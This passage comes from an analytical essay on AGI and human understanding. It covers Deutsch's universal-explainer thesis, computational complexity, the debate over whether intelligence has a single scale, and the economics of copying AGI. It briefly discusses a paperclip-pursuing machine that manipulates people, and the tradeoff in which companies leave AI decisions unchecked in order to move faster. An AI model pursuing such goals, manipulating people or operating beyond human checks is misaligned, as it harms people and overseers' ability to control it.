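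Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated the two. He calls people both universal explainers and universal computers, which would be redundant if the terms meant the same thing. On his view, a player would understand the engine's move by guessing its purpose and testing the guess against other positions. He also thinks people can understand things they cannot calculate. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function no computer could evaluate, physicists could still call it *f* and study its properties, although they could make fewer predictions.

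This answers the objection, but it means the proof about computation does very little to support the conjecture about explanation. The proof shows that a person with unlimited time could carry out the steps of any machine's thinking. Carrying out the steps isn't enough for understanding, so Deutsch needs a separate argument that people can always find an explanation of what the steps achieve. Experiments in teaching people what machines know can test this in particular cases, but no number of successes would prove it in general.

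### When a difference in degree is as large as one in kind

The last objection is that even if people could close the gap with enough time, they might need far more time than they have. Suppose a problem takes 10¹⁵ (a million billion) simple steps to solve. A person who did one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. A current AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations in a second.

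If the work could be divided, eight billion people doing one step a second each would need about 35 hours to do what one chip does in a second, and companies run chips by the hundred thousand. If each step depended on the one before, helpers would be no use. But the chip would lose most of its advantage too, because it reaches 10¹⁵ operations a second only by doing hundreds of thousands at once. It can do perhaps two billion steps in a row each second, which would take a person about 63 years.

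In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) explains why such numbers matter for arguments about what is possible in principle. He thinks philosophers are mistaken to pay much more attention to whether a problem is computable than to how long the computation would take, because the gap between quick and slow methods is often so vast that it amounts to a difference in kind. For example, writing down a thousand-digit number at one digit a second takes 17 minutes. Counting up to that number at the same speed only requires adding one at each step, but nobody could finish before the stars burned out.

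Aaronson's main example comes from mathematics. Suppose someone wants to know whether a statement has a proof that fits into 1,000 bits (ones and zeros). In principle, a computer could find out by trying every string of that length. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with 302 digits, and he notes that the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. The claim that people could find the proof "given enough time" is therefore true but has no practical use.

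Complexity theory classifies methods by how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. If the work grows like *n*² for a problem of size *n*, doubling the size quadruples the work. If it grows like 2ⁿ, adding one to the size doubles the work. Theorists usually call the first kind of method efficient and the second inefficient. The division is imperfect, because a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be too slow to use in practice. Aaronson says, however, that the division fits most real cases.

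Some problems grow so quickly with size that neither people nor machines can solve the large versions. One example is a lock with a row of on-off switches that opens for only one setting. In a day, a person trying one setting a second could open any such lock with 16 switches, and a chip trying 10¹⁵ settings a second could open any with 66. Neither would have a realistic chance of opening one with 1,000. Deutsch makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He accepts that people could not solve some versions of it within the age of the universe, but he attributes this to limited speed and memory, and argues that technology can raise people's speed and memory to match any other mind's.

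A machine would gain far more from a better method than from faster hardware, because a better method might find a solution without trying every possibility. Yet people could often check what it found. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by hand takes about 90,000 steps, or 25 hours at one step a second. But no known method lets an ordinary computer recover two primes of that size from their product in a practical amount of time, and much of the internet's encryption relies on this. If a machine found the primes, a person could confirm the answer by hand in a day or two. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved it, that finding a solution is sometimes far harder than checking one. A machine could therefore be far ahead of people at making discoveries but only slightly ahead at following them.

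Aaronson's argument undermines the step from "people could understand this eventually" to "people would not be far behind". It doesn't show that a person and a chip differ in kind. Complexity theorists study how work grows with the size of the problem, so they ignore any fixed advantage in speed, even a factor of 10¹⁵.

### How large the practical gap could be

Deutsch's main reply, which he gave to Patel, is that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. But current computers do their work outside the brain, so a person who wants to understand the result still has to think about it at human speed.

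How much this matters depends on how far an explanation can be shortened. Suppose a person can leave most of the 10¹⁵ steps to a chip and needs to think about only one in a billion of them. Working through those million steps at one a second, the person would understand the answer in about 12 days instead of 32 million years. A machine that could understand it in the one second the chip takes would still be about a million times faster. If the person had to think about one step in a thousand, it would take 32,000 years.

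Deutsch accepts that minds of the same kind can differ greatly in what they achieve. In *Creative Blocks* he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If he is right about explanation, people could eventually understand anything a machine discovered, but this sets no limit on how many discoveries the machine could make and use before people understood them.

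## The view that there is no single scale of intelligence

Some critics reject an assumption shared by Deutsch and the writers he argues against, that one mind can be smarter than another overall. They think of intelligence as a collection of abilities with no common unit, so "smarter than humans in general" has no definite meaning as a quantity. On their view, an AGI can be compared with people only on particular tasks, just as a hammer is better than a saw only for particular jobs.

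### Whether people are general

Chollet made an early version of the case in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He attributed the idea of an intelligence explosion partly to "a profound misunderstanding" of what intelligence is. In his view, all intelligence, including human intelligence, is fitted to an environment.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She thinks different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children's minds are still changing fast, which makes them quick to learn but poor at long-term planning. A machine might avoid this trade-off, since its designers could run one system that learns quickly alongside another that plans steadily.

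Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the argument at most length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say people seem general only because we judge generality by the tasks people do. Evolution made us good at walking, seeing and planning, and left us poor at much else. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever. Because it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better, they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

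Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain is general in Turing's sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is close to Deutsch's position. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

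That is true, but most possible problems are of no interest to anyone. Being unable to memorise a trillion random digits, for example, matters very little. Chess supports their case better, because people care about it and have studied it for centuries, yet a cheap computer still beats the best human players.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Suppose one method predicts that patterns will continue and another predicts that they will reverse. For every possible world that suits the first method, another suits the second, and the theorem gives both equal weight. In the actual world, the first method does much better. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions about its world, but one learner could still beat another on every problem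 that people care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform a system of the same size that handles many. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a system on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But a general machine could surpass people without matching the best specialised machines. For example, it could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and worse than a specialised robot at folding laundry, but still be better than any person at both.

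In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, so a system that knew no law but overtook the best lawyers after a week would score higher than one that needed a year. This resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, but Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to keep human performance as the benchmark. They expect an SAI system to consist of many specialised parts, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

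Proponents of SAI reject the idea of general intelligence, but they aim higher than most definitions of AGI require. With enough time to learn, an SAI system could beat people at everything people do. Most people would call such a system smarter than humans, and that comparison doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

### When "smarter in general" has a definite meaning

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. To build one, someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on every one and combine the results. One such scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, just as plausible, gave a very different figure. Forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence have the same problem, because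 plotting that growth requires a numerical measure of intelligence.

They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us, sometimes within one domain. An image classifier might label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think one such mistake shows that a system lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people are unintelligent. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people.

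The table shows how much the weights can matter. It gives the scores of three invented systems on five tasks, each marked out of 100.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 95 | 60 | 97 |
| Programming | 90 | 50 | 92 |
| Running a project | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| Finding the way around a building | 30 | 70 | 75 |
| Negotiation | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 60 | 65 | 83.2 |
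| **Average, software company's weights** | 76.5 | 60.5 | 89.1 |

With equal weights, B is ahead of A by five points. A software company with customers abroad might instead give translation 40 per cent of the weight, programming 30 per cent and each of the other tasks 10 per cent, which would put A ahead by 16 points. Neither is smarter in general, because which one ranks higher depends on what someone wants done.

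System C beats both under any weights, because it has the highest score on every task. Its smallest lead is two points, so its weighted average is at least two points higher than theirs. Majumdar proves a similar result, that the lowest average a system can get under any mix of tasks is its score on its worst task. Marking the tests differently could make C's leads much larger or smaller, including the gap between 72 and 70 in negotiation, but C would still be ahead as long as better work got a higher mark.

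The size of C's overall lead has no such fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who scores four. We can therefore say that C is smarter than A on these tasks, but not that it is 1.4 times as smart.

Few real systems will lead on everything. Suppose we add a sixth task, telling wines apart, on which A scores 20 and C scores 10. C no longer wins under every possible weighting. But if the other five tasks still count equally, A overtakes C only when wine tasting has about 70 per cent of the total weight, which few people outside the wine trade would give it. "Smarter in general" therefore has a definite meaning when one system is ahead on every task that matters, or is behind on so few that no reasonable weighting would reverse the order.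 In other cases, someone has to specify the weights first.

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, but they still see a clear qualitative gap between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees climb better than people do, and in Herrmann and colleagues' tests they beat toddlers at using a stick to pull in food. But only a very odd weighting of abilities would put chimpanzees ahead of adult humans overall.

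The usual definitions of superintelligence require a system to exceed people in virtually all domains, so the critique of a single scale does little to weaken them. It is a bigger problem for the idea of an AI at "the human level". A machine that was far better than people at half of all tasks and far worse at the other half would be neither above, below nor level with them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human brains and AI systems have different designs. They therefore think lopsided systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. They may be right, but this forecast about machines does not follow from the lack of a single scale.

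### Whether one number can describe AI systems

The choice of weights matters less when abilities are correlated. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number that partly predicts each person's score on every test. AI systems show a similar pattern.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses it to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. The method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its central formula predicts how well a model will do on a benchmark:

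expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, where α is 0.08, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent and one with a capability of 150 should score 59 per cent. On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent.

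These values aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. This method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common, as long as results from other models link them. For example, if some models were given tests one and two, and others were given tests two and three, the results on test two put all the models on the same scale.

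The numbers on that scale are partly a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. The size of each step depends on the formula, so the index has the same limitation as IQ.

A single number nevertheless fits AI models' scores fairly well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. Other researchers have calculated how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. With five tests, it would explain about a fifth of the variation if the results were unrelated, and all of it if they rose and fell exactly in step. In people, the figure is usually between 40 and 60 per cent.

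A single general factor often explains more of the variation in test scores among language models than among humans. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) put this share at 66 per cent across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. But a 2023 study by Burnell and others, cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

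A strong general factor among AI models need not be the same thing as the general factor in people. Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, models, unlike the people psychologists test, come in successive versions, and later ones are better at nearly everything. A sample that covers several years will therefore show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

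*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks, to reduce the effect of time. The leading factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. This might mean newer models are more specialised, but four models are too few to show it. With a sample that small, the leading factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

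Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for the factor. Models may have one underlying ability, and improving it would make them better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Similarly, large supermarkets stock more bread and more soap than small ones, even though the two products are unrelated.

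Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models had one general ability or several separate abilities that improved together. But after removing the main factor from the scores, Epoch found a weaker second pattern, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at tasks in which they act as agents, and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had focused on agents and the models' other skills had not kept up.

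Even a single factor that perfectly described how models differ from one another would not show where people belong on the scale. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single score cannot account for both patterns, so the lab gave each person or model four scores.

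The best models scored higher than every human group on science, though the tests mostly reward recall across a wide field. On long agentic tasks, the models were about level with skilled generalists. Experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. People also led on older question-and-answer tests, but nobody had tried the newest models on those. The data covered only 6 per cent of the possible results, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently.

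The lab finished this work at the end of August 2026, just before Astra's release. It expected models to pass the best human performers on abstract puzzles by mid-2028 if recent trends continued. If models led on all four scores, they would rank above people however the scores were weighted. For now the ranking depends on the weighting, so the lab's results support the critics' claim that people and AI systems have no single ranking.

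### Several meanings of one word

Another criticism is that writers on superintelligence change what they mean by "intelligence" partway through an argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, finds three meanings in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

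The essay's main example is the intelligence explosion. Like Good, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at designing AI, because designing AI is a cognitive task. This argument treats intelligence as a wide range of abilities, but he then models it as a single quantity that grows at a rate depending on how much of it the machine already has. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no single quantity for the machine to increase.

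The essay finds a similar shift in claims about a machine's powers and goals. A machine that was good only at planning might pursue an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, but might be unable to manipulate people. A machine with every human ability could manipulate people but could also reflect on what was worth doing, so the essay considers it very unlikely to stick to paperclips. A commenter replied that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have still held dangerous aims.

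The same commenter called the point about a single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. That seems right. If better programming lets a machine run more experiments, and better experiments show it how to program better, both skills can keep rising even if no number combines them. Bostrom's argument does need to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout, but it can use the word to mean the ability to do all human cognitive tasks, since these include designing AI. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder depends on the facts of AI research rather than the definition of intelligence.

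### People with their tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think power, meaning the ability to change the world, matters more than intelligence. People gain most of their power from tools. They can't fly or see a virus unaided, but they can do both with aircraft and microscopes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they would compare an AI system with people who have AI of their own, not with unaided people. Goldfeder and colleagues describe Narayanan and Kapoor's position as a third camp, which expects AI to have major effects but rejects both extreme hopes and extreme fears.

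The tools a human is allowed to use can completely change how they compare with an AI. No amount of training would let Carlsen match a top chess engine, but he can play just as well as the engine if he may consult it. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues fixed the technology in their comparison at 2010 levels.

But Carlsen adds little or nothing by copying the engine's moves. The engine increases his power because he can use it and it does what he wants. A tractor likewise helps only the farmers who can use it. An AI system would not add to a person's power if it belonged to someone else or pursued aims that the person did not share.

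Control also takes time. Suppose a company's AI can make 10,000 decisions a day and its manager can check 100. She can let 99 per cent of them through unchecked, or she can check them all and slow the system down a hundredfold. A competitor that left its AI unsupervised would move much faster than a company that checked everything, though it would catch fewer mistakes. People can keep pace with their tools only if they can trust them or can check the work without reading all of it.

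Comparing people with their tools also does not show whether a machine has thoughts that people cannot have. For example, a doctor can cure patients with a drug that a machine designed, even if no one understands why the drug works.

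## What AGI no smarter than people would add to human labour

Some people conclude that if no machine will ever have a thought people cannot follow, AGI would matter very little. They point out that the world already has more than eight billion general intelligences, and that one more of the same quality would do work that anyone can already hire a person to do. On this argument, parity AGI would be little more than extra labour, and only a machine smarter than people would change much.

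### Who holds this view

Few economists or philosophers seem to have defended the argument in this form. The fullest statement is probably *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, a 2019 blog post by a programmer who writes as George3d6. He counts the world's 7,714,576,923 people as AGIs, most of them available for less than two dollars an hour. He says nobody complains of a severe lack of humans, and 70 billion people wouldn't be much better than 7 billion, so he sees no reason to expect more from artificial brains. If mental labour were so valuable, he argues, its price would be soaring, and hundreds of millions of people with average brains would not be out of work.

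He doubts that a smarter machine would help much either, because he thinks a lack of tools and resources holds back progress more than a lack of intelligence does. Bronze Age smiths could not have made steel even if they had been cleverer, because they lacked hot enough furnaces and the trade networks to supply them.

Daniel Dennett (2019) came close to the first premise in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, where he wrote that the world has "a surfeit of natural conscious agents" to do any work that calls for one. But he was writing about responsibility, not economic value. He thought a robot whose owner can restore it from a backup could not sign a contract in its own right, because it has little to lose by breaking a promise. He wanted people to build tools instead of colleagues.

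In an interview recorded in 2024 (*Tyler Cowen*), Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen what would happen if the world's labour force doubled overnight. Cowen thought energy use would probably double over time, but he was not sure the effect on growth would be noticeable. He still guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy 16 to 22 per cent larger after 30 to 40 years than it would otherwise have been.

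George3d6's point about wages is weaker than it looks, because a wage reflects what one more worker can add with the equipment, schooling and institutions around them. People who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times as much for similar work, though they are no smarter than before. Low pay may therefore reflect a shortage of things to work with rather than a surplus of minds. This only partly helps the case for AGI, since its copies would need things to work with too.

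### How a copy differs from a hired person

The second premise, that AGI no smarter than people would do only what a hired person does, is the weakest. A reader commented under the post that speed, low cost and better coordination would make AGI "world-shakingly powerful even if it was no smarter than me". Genewein and colleagues list the properties of digital systems that would make this possible, none of which requires better thinking.

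The most important advantage is that an owner can copy a program together with everything it has learned. If a country wants 1,000 more experienced radiologists, 1,000 people must each train for about ten years. A company could train one AGI radiologist and make 999 copies. It could also halt 900 of them in a quiet month and restart them later with their skills intact.

An AGI could also work without rest, and faster than a person. A copy that ran all 168 hours of the week at ten times human speed would do a whole career's work, 42 years full-time, in one year. Hiring more people cannot match that speed when each step of the work depends on the one before.

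Copies might also share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 copies spend a week in 1,000 different factories. If software could merge their lessons, each copy would start the following week with about 19 years of factory experience. People have to put what they know into words to share it, and much of it gets lost. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems could share learning directly, by averaging the changes that experience makes to their internal settings.

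This last advantage is the least certain. Today's models are poor at any kind of lasting learning. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a system may not be able to learn how to make decisions from a record of another system's experience. They discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people's slow communication is partly a strength, because it forces them to form simple, general models of the world. A machine that could exchange everything in full might never need to form such models.

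Copies of an AGI would also share its faults. A second radiologist is useful partly because she trained elsewhere and misses different tumours, whereas a thousand copies of one system would tend to miss the same ones.

These are all differences in degree, since enough people with enough time could do the same work, but they could still be very large. A group of ordinary minds large enough to outperform every existing organisation would meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, even if no member could think of anything a person couldn't. *Superintelligence 5* suggests imagining a world in which anyone could cheaply and perfectly copy people, along with their skills, and describes that change as transformative on its own.

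### Ten million copies

How much labour a parity AGI adds depends on how many copies its owners can afford to run. Suppose a company runs 10 million copies at human speed. A person works 40 hours a week and a copy works 168, so the copies do the work of 42 million people. That would add only about 1 per cent to the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. At ten times human speed, the copies would do the work of 420 million people, or about 12 per cent of the workforce.

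The copies would add proportionally more to research, because the world has only about 10 million full-time researchers. If all the copies did research at human speed, they would do about four times as much work as today's researchers. At ten times human speed, they would do 42 times as much.

Ten million copies is plausible on some assumptions and far too high on others. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A current AI chip can do about as many, so if an AGI needed as much computing as a brain, 10 million copies would need about 10 million chips. But the economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates for the brain of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and at those rates the copies would need between 100 million and 10 billion chips. An AGI might also need much more or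 much less computing than a brain, and a copy that thinks ten times as fast probably needs at least ten times the computing power.

The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computing available after allowing for better software, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on it has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. The product of these factors is 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten.

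The table starts with labour equivalent to that of 42 million full-time workers and assumes that all growth in effective compute goes into running more copies. In the last column, spending stays constant, so effective compute grows only through better hardware and software. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate this growth at fourfold a year.

| Years from the start | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | Constant spending, fourfold a year |
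|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 million | 42 million |
| 1 | 420 million | 168 million |
| 2 | 4.2 billion | 672 million |
| 3 | 42 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 4 | 420 billion | 10.8 billion |

Together, the copies would do more work than all the world's people within two years on the faster path and within four on the slower one, even though no copy would be smarter than the first.

The faster path could not last long without enormous economic growth. If spending on hardware kept multiplying by 2.5 every year, it would be more than 9,500 times as high after a decade. Companies might also use much of the new computing power for research or simulations, and later systems might need more computing power per copy. Genewein and colleagues mention these possibilities and say their growth estimate could be significantly too high or too low.

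### What growth models predict

A company can build a factory in a year or two, but raising and educating a worker takes about two decades. A growing economy therefore accumulates machines much faster than people, and each extra machine adds less when there are few people to use it. If money could buy workers as easily as machines, this limit would disappear. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek argues that once machines can replace all human labour, an economy can reproduce everything it needs for production, so its growth rate will rise.

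Robin Hanson made an early version of this case. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about emulations, copies of particular human brains running as software. They think no better than the people they came from, but their owners can copy them and run them faster. In his 2001 model of machine intelligence, summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, costly machines first take only the tasks that suit them best and later do most jobs. The economy's annual growth rate rises from 4.3 per cent to about 40 per cent, close to the rate at which computers improve, and its doubling time falls from more than 16 years to about two.

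Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year, which they call explosive growth. Their first calculation assumes no technical progress at all. The economy saves part of its output and spends it on machines and AI workers, each as productive as an average American worker. Growth exceeds 30 per cent if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

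where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that enough hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000, which meets the condition if the economy saves about 20 per cent of its output. Western countries have often saved that much, and some East Asian countries have saved far more.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output. At the top of the range Restrepo cites, one AI worker would cost $15 million. But these figures use 2023 hardware prices. If costs fell fourfold a year, a tenfold underestimate would delay the result by less than two years, and a thousandfold underestimate by about five.

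The second calculation adds new ideas. Their model has two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Y is output and K is the stock of everything that money can buy more of, now including AI workers. A is productivity, or how much output a given stock yields, and I is investment in research. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K grows. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. The exponent φ measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as productivity rises, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps.

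One well-known estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. If β is 1, an economy that doubles its workers, machines and research effort eventually produces about 2.5 times as much. It can then invest 2.5 times as much, and each round of growth comes faster than the last. Growth accelerates in this way whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1, so with this estimate β only has to exceed about 0.68.

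Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar happened through most of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because companies would build more of them as the economy grew. The model fits the historical record moderately well, but nobody has tested it on an economy with anything like AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

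Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines take over harder and harder tasks. If there is a hardest task that people can do, machines can eventually do it too. In simulations where this takes between 5 and 20 years, the economy grows up to ten times as fast as it would on its old path, and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks left, machines never replace everyone and wages may rise forever.

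*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) addresses parity AGI most directly. Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing, and distinguishes this from superintelligence. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which it doesn't. He concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work.

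This may seem to contradict the usual economic advice that everyone should specialise in what they do relatively well. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of two kinds of bottleneck work, running power stations and managing projects. People can supply 100 units of work and computers 1,000. If people did all the managing and computers did all the rest, output would stop at 100 however many computers the economy added. If computers also did some of the managing, the economy could split all 1,100 units evenly between the two kinds of work and produce 550. With 10,000 units of computing, it could produce 5,050.

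In this example people still contribute 100 units, but their share of all the work falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. Restrepo's model has the same pattern. People still earn something, because their work saves costly computing, and on average they earn more than before AGI. But their share of total income falls towards zero as output grows in line with computing.

Restrepo finds no singularity, even if AGI does all the scientific work. His conclusion sounds much more cautious than Erdil and Besiroglu's mainly because he treats the growth of computing as given, while they let a richer economy build more AI workers. By his figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in less than three years. His result therefore rules out infinite growth but allows growth far faster than any country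 has sustained.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and call his predictions striking. But the predictions depend on computing becoming abundant, which he assumes rather than derives.

### Work that machines do not do

The sceptic has a better argument than the one about billions of existing minds, which is that extra minds cannot help much if something else is in short supply. Suppose a worker spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that a machine can now do instantly and for nothing. She can spend all 40 hours on what is left, which used to take eight, so she gets five times as much done. No improvement in the machine can raise that figure while she still has to do the rest herself. In general,

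output multiple = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

where a is the share of the work that the machine does and k is how many times faster it does it. Automating 80 per cent of a job raises output at most fivefold. Automating 95 per cent raises it at most twentyfold, and 99 per cent a hundredfold.

Cowen applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He guesses that government, health care, education and non-profits make up about half of the US economy, and thinks they would take perhaps 30 years to adopt AI properly. If people want the output of both halves in fixed proportions, and the slow half doesn't improve, even infinite productivity in the other half could only double total output. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) adds that slow sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy over time. For instance, as factories got more productive, manufactured goods became cheap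 while the cost of a string quartet's performance kept rising.

Patel objected that the usual reason for this is a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that other things would then be scarce, such as energy, permission from regulators, and the public's willingness to accept change. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply of clean water, though engineers have long known how to provide one.

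There is evidence of such bottlenecks in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If people wrote code 2.8 times as fast and released 1.3 times as much software, the formula implies that writing code was about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent. These estimates are rough because 180 per cent is the top of a range. The study also found that downloads did not rise to match releases, which suggests a further limit, either because the extra programs were less useful or because people had no time to try them.

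But the study measured people using AI tools, and those people still had to decide what to build, test it and get others to agree to a release. Parity AGI could, by definition, do most or all of that. Machines' share of purely mental work could then approach 100 per cent, and the limit in the formula would disappear. The argument is therefore much weaker against parity AGI than against today's systems.

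People would still do the work that AGI cannot do, is not allowed to do, or that customers don't want it to do. Physical work needs robots, and experiments and clinical trials take time however many AGIs there are. Laws may require a human judge or doctor. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

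Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is very strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Some people surely would, but he also argues that much of the work left to people would be supplementary, so it would not hold back growth. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he suggests that the economy may be able to keep growing without much of the work people do now, so nobody may ever bother to automate it. On this view, the economy could grow very fast while many jobs stayed the same.

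Cowen and the growth modellers therefore disagree mainly about which work is a bottleneck and for how long. Cowen's forecast is reasonable if hospitals take 30 years to adopt AI and people want more health care as they get richer. It is less reasonable if new AI-run clinics can compete with those hospitals, as Patel's point about barbershops implies.

### Whether more minds bring more ideas

Growth models also assume that more researchers produce more ideas, but EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* finds a "puzzling disconnect" between that assumption and experience, because the economy has already added a great many researchers. Cowen thinks the quality of the best people and institutions matters more than numbers, and notes that Renaissance Florence had only about 60,000 people.

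One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by a similar factor over that period, and he guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as fast as the number of journals. He concluded that adding more scientists now accomplishes almost nothing, mainly because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others produce.

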